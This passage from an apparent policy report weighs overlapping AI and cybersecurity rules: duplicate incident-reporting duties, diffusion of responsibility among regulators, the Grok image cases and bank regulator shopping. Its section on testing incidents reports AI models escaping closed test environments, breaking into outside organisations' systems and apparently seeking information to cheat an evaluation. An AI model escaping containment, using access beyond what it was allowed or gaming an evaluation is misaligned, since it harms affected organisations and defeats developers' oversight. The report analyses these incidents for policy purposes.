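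Evaluators also need developers' employees to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that all three dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but employees elsewhere may become more cautious either way. SB 53 might not reassure them, because it protects staff who report serious dangers to public authorities or certain colleagues, but not those who report them to a private evaluator.

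A public authority could require a company to hand over material that METR could only request. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. From 2028 the Illinois auditor will have a continuing right to unredacted material, and so could compare the public and private versions of a report like August's. The auditor might still well approve such a report, because "less than a factor of two" was literally true, the Illinois ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the audit covers compliance with the act, not the size of the risk. To obtain a finding like METR's without the company's permission, a legislature would have to give an evaluator the auditor's right to documents and ask it for an independent judgement of the danger.

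## Do repeated reporting duties take effort away from security?

When an auditor asks a frontier developer for test results, an engineer who would otherwise be working on safety often has to find and explain them. Some opponents of overlapping rules think these interruptions add up, leaving a company with three duties on the same risk less secure than it would be with one. Cybersecurity is the best place to test this claim, because duplicate duties there are older and better documented than in AI. The evidence comes from another field, but an attack on an AI service triggers many of the same duties.

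### Measured and unmeasured work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made the underlying argument in a 1991 article in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

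The result depends on whether the tasks compete for the same working time. If they do, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer may then do best to offer only a weak reward for the measured task, or none, even if that task is easy to measure.

A regulator can easily see whether a report arrived on time, but not whether an engineer spent the afternoon looking for intruders. Suppose a security team has 100 hours a week. It spends *s* hours on security and *p* hours on paperwork, and chooses the split that makes this sum as large as possible:

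20√*s* + *k*√*p*

Here *k* stands for how much the team gains from paperwork, mainly by avoiding penalties. The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task is worth less than the one before. The best split satisfies

*s* ÷ *p* = (20 ÷ *k*)²

If *k* is 10, the ratio is 4, so the team spends 80 hours on security and 20 on paperwork. If a second authority adds its own forms and fines and doubles *k* to 20, the team spends 50 hours on each. The team then spends 30 fewer hours a week on security, even though nobody decided that security mattered less.

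This example assumes the company can't add staff. If it paid for 160 hours instead of 100, the team would again spend 80 on security, and the second authority would cost the company money without making it less secure. A large company can afford the extra hours more easily than a small vendor.

The example also assumes that paperwork is useless to the team. But to report how an attacker got in, a team has to find out, which it needs to do anyway. Holmström and Milgrom call tasks that support each other in this way complements, and rewarding one increases effort on the other. The first report on an attack probably complements good security work, but a fourth report with the same facts in a different order is much less likely to.

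Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing jobs so that one person does the measurable work and another does the rest. A bank can do this by having its compliance department write the reports. This division helps less in the first days after an attack, when only the engineers know what happened.

### One attack, six reports

Suppose an EU bank buys a credit-scoring service from an AI vendor, which built it on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. The vendor is large enough to fall under NIS2 as a cloud provider. The bank installs the vendor's software, which sends applicants' details to a model that the vendor runs in the cloud. An attacker exploits a flaw in the software and copies thousands of applicants' names, incomes and debts, but does not touch the frontier developer's model.

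The table shows what each law requires in early December 2026. A CSIRT (computer security incident response team) helps the victims of attacks, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadlines | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Bank to financial supervisor | Major incident, judged by its effects on critical services, clients and data | 4 hours after the bank classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after the bank learns of it; update 72 hours after the first report; final report a month after the update | What happened and why it is major; later, causes, costs and recovery |
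| GDPR | Bank to data protection authority | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the bank learns of it | Kinds of data, number of people, likely consequences, response |
| NIS2 | Vendor to CSIRT or national cybersecurity authority | Significant incident, such as severe disruption or considerable damage to others | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report a month after the second | Suspected crime and effects abroad; then severity and technical traces; then cause |
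| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendor to CSIRT and ENISA | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available | Countries affected; then the flaw and how users can protect themselves; then details of the fix |
| AI Act: general-purpose model | Developer to AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice allows 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The incident and possible remedies |
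| AI Act: high-risk system | Vendor to national authority | Serious incident, such as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Usually 15 days; for credit scoring, in practice from December 2027 | The incident, its link to the AI system and the response |

Suppose both companies learn of the attack at noon on Monday, and the bank classifies it as major at 6 p.m. The bank's first DORA report is due by 10 p.m. By noon on Tuesday, the vendor must send early warnings under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. By noon on Thursday, the vendor must send a fuller report under each of those laws, and the bank must send its GDPR report. That makes six reports to authorities in the first 72 hours. A seventh, the bank's DORA update, is due by 10 p.m. on Thursday if the bank sent its first DORA report right at the deadline.

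The companies also have to tell people other than authorities. The vendor must inform the bank without undue delay, and the bank will probably have to warn the applicants, because criminals could use their financial details for fraud.

Neither AI Act duty adds a report in the first 72 hours. The high-risk duty does not yet apply in practice, and the developer probably has nothing to report because the attacker did not reach its model. If the attacker had stolen the model's weights, the developer would have to file its own report, but it would have five days to do so under the Code.

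The bank's two reports share some facts but have different uses. The financial supervisor needs to know whether the bank can keep operating, while the data protection authority needs to know who might be harmed. The vendor's four reports are more repetitive. The NIS2 and Cyber Resilience Act deadlines match for the first two rounds, and both sets of reports may go to the same national team.

Suppose an early notice takes four staff hours and a fuller report takes 16. The bank needs 4 + 16 = 20 hours and the vendor needs 2 × 4 + 2 × 16 = 40, for a total of 60. If the vendor has five people responding to the attack for 12 hours a day, they have 180 hours over the three days, and the reports take up 22% of that time. If one set of reports could satisfy both laws, the vendor would need 20 hours, or 11%.

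These hours are assumptions and probably overstate the repetition, since an employee who has written one report can copy much of it into the next. But the employee still has to check which definition applies, and correct every version when the engineers discover that the attacker took more than they had thought.

### Evidence from the United States

In September 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security sent Congress an inventory of federal rules on reporting cyber incidents. It listed 45 requirements in force across 22 agencies, and seven more that had been proposed. Most companies fall under only a few of them, so the total is a poor measure of any one company's burden. Differences between the requirements matter more. At the end of 2023, a listed bank had 36 hours to notify its banking regulator of a serious incident, and four business days to tell investors after deciding that the incident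 was material to them.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) asked the public about conflicting security rules in the same year. ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) reports 86 responses from 11 of the 16 sectors the government treats as critical infrastructure, and from trade associations, nonprofits and research organisations. The respondents, many of them membership bodies, together represented more than 15,000 businesses, states and other organisations.

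A financial industry council wrote that many chief information security officers spend 30% to "upwards of 50 percent" of their time on regulatory compliance. Many other respondents reported that complying with several rules on the same risk had reduced what they spent on security programmes, as the multitask argument predicts.

However, the figure is weak evidence that duplication harms security. It covers only the time of security chiefs, whose job includes dealing with regulators, not that of the engineers who work for them. Some compliance work, such as testing whether former employees can still log in, is also security work. The figure also doesn't separate repeated duties from those a single rule would still impose. If a security chief spends 40% of the week on compliance and a quarter of that is repetition, removing the repetition would free 10% of the week, or half a day.

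The figure also isn't specifically about reports on attacks. ONCD's *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023) told respondents not to comment on incident-reporting rules, because another federal body was already working on them. Many respondents would also benefit from lighter regulation, whatever its effect on security. But R Street Institute's *Navigating the Complexities of U.S. Cybersecurity Regulation Harmonization* found that most respondents preferred rules for their own sector to a uniform approach, though they commonly wanted fewer bodies to handle reports and audits.

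The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has firmer evidence of inconsistency. In 2020 it compared the security rules that four federal agencies imposed on state governments holding their data. Between 49% and 79% of each agency's requirements had specifications that conflicted with another agency's, such as how many failed log-ins to allow before locking an account. A state can usually meet all four agencies' rules by following the strictest, but it still has to work out which is strictest and show each agency separately that it complies.

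GAO has relied more on what companies and officials told it about the effects of repeated reporting. OODA Loop cites a senior GAO official's estimate that security chiefs in finance spend about 30–40% of their time on compliance. This is close to the industry council's figure and may not be independent of it. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultancy's account of a recent GAO panel, a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

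Congress tried to create a common system in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. An operator that already sends much the same information to another agency on a similar deadline can skip the CISA report, but only if the two agencies have agreed to share it.

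Four years later, the duty still hasn't started. CISA missed the legal deadline for the detailed rule and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, when Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA had added more technical detail to its existing reporting form.

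National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). But other agencies are still adding reporting duties. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) describes a coming rule that will give federal contractors 72 hours to report breaches. Unless CISA reaches agreements with the other agencies, CIRCIA could require many companies to file one more report.

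### Do these rules reduce harm?

None of the American evidence on burden compares attacks before and after a duplicate duty began. Research on the benefits of reporting has come closer to measuring harm. American states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. In a 2011 article in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used this difference in timing to compare identity theft across states from 2002 to 2009, based on complaints to the FTC. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average.

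The study counted thefts instead of breaches, so its results weren't distorted by the usual rise in reported incidents when a reporting duty begins. The effect is modest, and an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The study also doesn't show whether the effect came from companies improving their security to avoid bad publicity or from people protecting themselves after a warning. Only the first would show that reporting makes companies more secure, though both reduce harm.

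Studies of American health care suggest that an organisation's reason for adopting a security measure affects how well it works. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2014) found that organisations that invested in security before suffering a breach had fewer failures later, but that the benefit was smaller when outside requirements prompted the investment. Corey Angst and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 hospitals and found that security technology did less to prevent breaches in hospitals that seemed to adopt it mainly for appearances. They inferred which hospitals these were from traits such as size and age, and did not observe how staff used the technology. Both results are consistent with compliance theatre, but neither shows that a second rule makes organisations less safe.

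Some measured evidence supports having a reporting duty, but the claim that repeating it damages security rests mostly on testimony. That testimony is still plausible for small teams in the days after an attack. It justifies removing repeated requirements if people lose no protection, but it is a poor reason to abolish the duty to report.

### Reporting once

The European Commission proposed such a remedy on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act came from the same package, but the part on incident reports has moved more slowly. Under the proposal, a company would file a report for all the relevant authorities through a single online portal run by ENISA. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* sums up the idea as "report once, share many". Its list of laws the portal would cover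 includes the GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, and laws on critical infrastructure and digital identity, but not the AI Act.

A portal of this kind would keep every authority informed, so it would preserve any protection that comes from several of them examining an attack. But it would remove less work than the slogan suggests. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that NIS2's triggers, deadlines and required content would stay the same, and that ENISA would forward each report to the national authorities. The vendor in the example would use one website but might still have to prepare most of the same text.

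Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026), in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, report similar doubts about a central portal, which can cut duplicate filings but may have limited effect if the laws keep different thresholds and definitions or if the portal lacks resources. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, argues in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that "simplification cannot stop at the portal" and asks for one template, aligned deadlines and the inclusion of the AI Act.

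France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal itself in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They warned in March that the portal would gather information about the weaknesses of public and private organisations from 27 countries in one place. An attacker who broke in could learn which organisations were vulnerable, and a failure of the portal could interrupt reporting across the EU.

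An outage is an easier problem to solve than theft. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, the proposal includes a pilot and a fallback for when the portal is down. But the portal would not reduce the number of authorities that hold each report, and it would add a much more valuable target for thieves unless it deleted reports soon after forwarding them. The EU has already accepted some of this risk, since under the Cyber Resilience Act, reports of flaws that attackers are exploiting go through a common platform that ENISA manages.

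The governments also argued that reporting is part of getting help, because a national CSIRT that receives a report can advise the victim during the attack. They said small companies may trust a team they already know more than a distant portal. Most organisations operate in only one or a few EU countries, they added, so a central portal would complicate reporting for many of them to help a minority. CENTR similarly argues that even international companies typically deal with one member state under these laws, because supervision depends on where they are established. This weakens the case for an EU-wide portal, but it doesn't address the problem of a bank that must report to two authorities in the same country.

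The six instead proposed an ENISA website that would tell companies where and how to report, without collecting the reports itself. They also wanted to align deadlines, templates and definitions, and agree on a common set of facts for companies to report. This is close to what DIGITALEUROPE wants, although the two sides disagree about the portal. Common definitions and templates would save more of the vendor's 40 hours than a new website would, because most of that time goes into preparing the reports.

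The Council, which represents the member states, largely sided with the six on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council's position replaces the EU portal with an entry point in each country and adds an EU information point. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that companies would also have to notify the data protection authority of a breach only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

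The longer deadline keeps the duty to report but gives engineers more time. In the example, it would reduce the reports due in the first 72 hours from six to five. The higher threshold would remove some reports altogether, so a data protection authority would no longer automatically hear about many minor breaches, even if the same faulty AI service had caused all of them. A short common form for minor breaches would save much of the work and still let the authority notice the pattern.

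None of this is law yet, so the bank and the vendor still have six reports to send. The Council and Parliament have to agree on a text first. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported in October that Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful, because a split within the largest political group has paused Parliament's negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December notice from the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

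If the Council's version becomes law, countries will probably open their entry points at different times. Researchers could then compare how quickly companies contain attacks before and after each one opens, much as Romanosky and colleagues compared American states. That would be a more direct test of whether repeated reports harm security than asking security chiefs how they spend their time.

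## When several authorities can act, does one of them?

If a company's report on an attack reaches several authorities, each may leave the work to another. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané described it in 1968 to explain why people in a group often fail to help in an emergency. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) turned the idea into a game in which everyone benefits if one player acts, but each player does better if someone else does it.

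The earlier calculation, in which three independent checks missed only 2.7% of hazards, assumed that each authority did its work regardless of the others. In Diekmann's game, each authority chooses whether to act, and adding authorities can make it less likely that any of them does.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose *n* authorities know about a harm and any one of them could stop it alone. An authority that acts loses *k*, in staff time and perhaps litigation. If nobody acts, each authority loses *b*, for example through public blame, and *b* is larger than *k*. They all decide at the same time.

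A sole authority will act, because *k* is less than *b*. Two or more would each prefer that another did it. Let *q* be the probability that an authority waits. If it acts, it pays *k* for certain. If it waits, it loses *b* only when all the others wait too, which has probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. The two options must cost the same in equilibrium. If waiting were cheaper, everyone would wait, and then acting would be better. If acting were cheaper, everyone would act, and then waiting would cost nothing. So

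*k* = *b* × *q*ⁿ⁻¹

which gives *q* = (*k*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The probability that all *n* authorities wait is then

*q*ⁿ = (*k*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

The table shows the results when acting costs a fifth as much as the loss, so that *k*/*b* = 0.2.

| Number of authorities | Chance that each one waits | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
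| 10 | 84% | 17% |

The chance that nobody acts approaches 20% as the group grows. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) found that this chance also rises with group size when several players volunteer but only one of them has to do the work. Waiting doesn't save the authorities money, because in equilibrium each has an expected cost of *k*, the same as if it always acted.

The table overstates how reliable a sole authority is, because real authorities are sometimes unable to act. Suppose each authority has an independent 10% chance of being too short-staffed to act, and the others can't tell when it is. A sole authority then fails 10% of the time. The figures for groups stay the same, because authorities that can act know that others may be unable to, so they wait for each other less often. Two or three authorities therefore fail less often than one, but five fail more often.

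### Why real regulators may not wait

Diekmann (1993) points out that the game also has an equilibrium for each player in which that player always acts and the rest always wait, but that players usually can't reach these equilibria without coordination. A law that names a lead authority provides that coordination. Unequal stakes may do the same, since everyone expects the children's regulator to deal with a harm to children.

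Regulators can also watch one another. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that players who can see what the others do must decide how long to wait for someone else to act first. For regulators, the likely problem is then delay, which would not show up in a count of cases that nobody ever opened.

Acting first can also bring credit. In its February update on Grok, Ofcom described itself as "one of the first regulators in the world to act". If the credit is worth more than the effort, *k* is negative and no authority has a reason to wait. A legal duty to act makes inaction worse for the authority that has the duty. The AI Office's duty to answer a national authority's request within four months is a weak version, because the Office can refuse the request.

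Even the effect of group size depends on the assumptions. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) assumes that players somewhat dislike odds they can't estimate, and finds that large groups then always include a volunteer. More authorities can also help if they can share the cost of an investigation.

The model also assumes that every authority knows about the harm and that any one of them has the power to end it. These assumptions matter more for AI, and the two most prominent cases of 2026 differed from the model on both.

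### Sexualised images made with Grok

The images were easy to find because users posted them on X. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December 2025. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reported, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

Ofcom (2026) gave X only four days from first contact to explain itself. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks digital regulation, lists Ofcom's later steps, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes how the EU came to ban such tools. The timeline combines these with the other authorities' steps.

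| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Law | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Contacted X |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Opened a formal investigation |
| By 15 January | X | | Said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened a formal investigation |
| 3 February | ICO | Data-protection law | Opened an investigation of X and xAI |
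| 17 February | Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Announced a test of X and Grok using its own accounts and devices |
| March | Council and European Parliament | AI Act | Each added a ban to its version of the amendment |
| 24 July | EU | AI Act | Published the amendment |
| 14 October | Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Narrowed its investigation to illegal content |
| 2 December | EU | AI Act | Ban took effect |

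Malaysia went further, with a nationwide restriction on Grok that took effect on the day Ofcom opened its case, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). Action under consumer law is harder to find. Ofcom's February update mentions the ICO and the Commission, but no consumer-protection case.

The authorities showed little sign of waiting for one another. The Commission opened its case three weeks after Ofcom first contacted X, and the ICO opened its own about a week later. PPC Land reports that the Commission had sent X a request for information months earlier, on 19 September, partly about antisemitic content that Grok had produced in mid-2025. That request makes it less likely that the Commission was following Ofcom, but it did not prevent the next problem with Grok.

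EU law also makes clear who is in charge. When the Commission opens formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, national regulators that could in principle have acted lose their powers over the suspected breach. This removes the reason to wait for another authority to act, but if the Commission is slow, no national regulator can take over.

### What changed in the product

X first limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. It went further under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* describes one of the new measures as a geoblock, which stops users from making such images in places where they are illegal. Because a geoblock depends on where the user is, it would do little for a woman in Britain if someone in a country without such a law uploaded her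 photograph.

X announced its main changes ten days after Ofcom first contacted it, before the Commission or the ICO had opened a case. Those two cases therefore can't have caused the January changes, although X may have expected the cases. Their value depends on what they add later, such as safeguards in standalone Grok or a ruling on X's risk reports. When the Commission opened its case, an official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission.

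The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Grok still produced sexualised images of people on request, even when users said the people had not consented. The article doesn't say when the tests were done, so the results may describe Grok as it was months earlier.

One change can be traced much more clearly to Ofcom's investigation. While gathering evidence, Ofcom itself found that some accounts without a verified age could still see pornography that X was supposed to keep behind age checks. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The hazard arose only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the Grok images.

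The main question, whether X broke the law, has taken much longer. By mid-October Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision, and it had set aside its assessment of X's duties to children to finish the rest sooner. The Commission's case was still open in early December.

Opening a case takes little work and brings credit, while finishing one takes years of staff time and may end in court. In the model, *k*/*b* may therefore be tiny for the first step. If it is 0.02, the chance that none of three authorities opens a case is only 0.3%. The incentive to leave the work to others may return once press coverage fades, when each authority can point to the others' open cases. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has slowed the Grok cases, because complicated investigations are slow anyway.

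### Adding the missing prohibition

When the Grok images appeared, the AI Act already banned some uses of AI, but not making sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not add such a ban. The Council put one into its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament included an equivalent ban at the same time. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining.

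The ban had to cover Grok without making every image generator illegal, so it applies to tools intended for such images, and to other tools only if they lack reasonable safeguards. According to the recitals of the amendment published by the European Union, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably make the images less likely, even when users try to get around them. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The ban covers only realistic depictions, and users break it only if they use a system to make such images.

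The ban gave the AI Office a rule on making images, which Ofcom lacked for standalone Grok. But it came almost eleven months after Ofcom first contacted X. That was fast for EU legislation, partly because a bill amending the AI Act happened to be before the Council and Parliament already. Without it, the Commission would have had to propose a new one.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

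In the second case, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. It did not know who was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a closed test environment, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. According to KQED, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

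Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet, as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The company found three incidents, in which models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models' prompt described their environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's real data.

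| Date in 2026 | What happened | Rule that required it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | None named |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | None; the disclosure was voluntary |
| 23 July | Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests | None named |
| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular and tried to tell the three organisations | None named |
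| 30 July | Anthropic published its account | None named |
| Early August | Meta disclosed a similar incident | None under California's AI law |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing | None named |
| 10 August | A Californian official told a legislative hearing that the OpenAI attack did not require a report | |
| 9 September | Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate | None; a contract |

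In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. It is unclear which authorities, if any, Google and Meta told, or when.

Anthropic wrote that it had notified Irregular, the affected organisations, and the operators of a public software registry that one model had misused. It did not name any public authority or any law that required a report. An authority may still have known, since companies can brief governments privately. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

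Late detection was a bigger problem than slow reporting. Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, contacted the organisations three days later and told the public three days after that, sooner than California's 15-day limit would have required. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't prompt the company to look for one. Anthropic looked because of OpenAI's disclosure. This is good evidence that publishing an incident can reduce risk elsewhere, because Anthropic would otherwise probably have kept running tests with an open connection.

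The British incident supports Scott Sagan's warning that an extra check can cause harm. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and that the model then took unauthorised actions online. More testers may catch more dangerous models, but each must also contain the models it tests.

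### Why the reporting laws did not apply

Of the three American state laws on frontier developers, only California's SB 53 was in force that summer. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the August hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says Anthropic's and Meta's incidents did not trigger the law either.

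SB 53 does not exempt testing before release as such, and it even requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Its threshold is based on the severity of the harm. An incident generally counts if someone dies or is injured because a developer lost control of a model or its weights, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. The bar for a catastrophic risk is about as high as in Illinois, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. As far as anyone has disclosed, the summer's incidents injured no one and cost far less than that bar.

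Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's incident comes closest, since its models broke out of their environment and, as Mission Local reports, some 700 agents joined the attack. Lawyers could dispute whether this was deception and how much it revealed about catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it "far from clear" whether the breach required a report under the California, New York or Illinois definitions. Anthropic's models fit less well, because they reached the internet through a connection that the testers had left open by mistake.

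Whether a model has been released matters more in the EU, because the AI Act applies mainly to models on the market. One attack could therefore involve a released model that the Act covers and an unreleased one that it may not. The Code of Practice's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches might cover a model's attack on another company, but the public does not know whether any developer made such a report. The public would not know in California either, because incident reports there are exempt from public-records requests, according to CounselStack's text of the law. The lack of a public statement from either authority is therefore weak evidence that it did nothing.

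Other laws don't clearly apply. Laws against hacking usually require intent, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have meant to enter those systems. If the database held personal data, the organisation that owned it might have had to report a breach, but only once it had noticed the breach.

The closest thing to an outside investigation came from a contract between METR and Anthropic. It gives METR access to test records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The contract runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. METR may well learn more than California's emergency office could under SB 53, but only because Anthropic chose to give it access.

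### What separated the two cases

The failures in these two cases had more to do with missing powers and information than with authorities waiting for each other, so neither case looks much like the volunteer's dilemma. Several authorities acted on Grok when one might have been enough to start with. In California, the office that receives incident reports concluded that nobody had been required to send it one.

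Authorities' access to information explains a good part of the difference. Anyone with an X account could see the Grok images, and victims could complain. The evidence of the testing incidents was in company records, which no authority was reading. More authorities would not have helped unless one had a right to inspect those records or a company had a duty to search them.

The laws also differ in what triggers them. Ofcom could open a case into whether X had assessed its risks properly without first showing how many people the images had harmed, and the Commission asked a similar question under the Digital Services Act. Under SB 53, whether a developer must report an incident depends mainly on the damage done or on signs of a catastrophic risk, so a near miss that reveals an unsafe test environment may not have to be reported. SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks,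 which might have given the attorney general another basis for a case, but no such case over the incidents has become public.

The authorities in the Grok case also had different jobs. Ofcom's investigation did not relieve the ICO of its responsibility for personal data, so neither gained much by leaving the case to the other. Two regulators with identical powers over X would have had a stronger reason to wait for each other. This supports giving authorities different tasks on the same risk, as long as the tasks leave no gap like the one around standalone Grok.

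Both cases were famous, so they provide limited evidence about ordinary ones. Regulators gain credit for acting on a scandal, and journalists write about the cases that someone opens. If three authorities each receive a dull report about a faulty insurance chatbot and none follows it up, the public will probably never hear of it. Diffusion of responsibility is most likely in the cases that leave the least evidence. Records of reports that several authorities received, with the date when each first responded, would be a better test than either scandal.

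OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it once opposed. In September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). New York's and Illinois's laws will use definitions close to California's, so an incident like the summer's could fall outside all three. The states could close this gap by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, regardless of the damage. Three state offices would then receive the same report, and each would have some reason to wait for the others unless the laws specified which one had to respond.

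## Do companies move to the weaker regulator?

A company can sometimes choose its regulator. If it picks the least demanding one, or gets easier treatment because it could leave, having several regulators may make people less safe than having one. The best measurements of this forum shopping come from American banks, because they can choose between regulators that apply much the same rules. This evidence is about finance rather than AI, and there are two separate questions to answer: whether some regulators are more lenient, and whether companies move to them for that reason.

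### Two supervisors, the same banks

An American bank can get its charter from the federal government or from a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. A state bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state banks, every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank can't choose the more lenient examiner in a bad year.

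*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare federal and state supervisors' ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on the bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of serious downgrades, meaning those to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one.

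The banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal supervision. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal examination, which suggests they worried more about federal examiners.

State regulators disputed the study. Their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, formally replied to an early version (CSBS (2012)), and state officials objected that two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system. Because the rotation was fixed, differences between banks are unlikely to explain the gap, but we can't tell from ratings alone whether the states were too lenient or the federal supervisors too strict.

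Later outcomes suggest that state regulators were too soft. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", meaning one rated 4 or 5. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove cause and effect. They used ratings of 4 or 5 because actual failures were rare, but these ratings are themselves supervisors' opinions.

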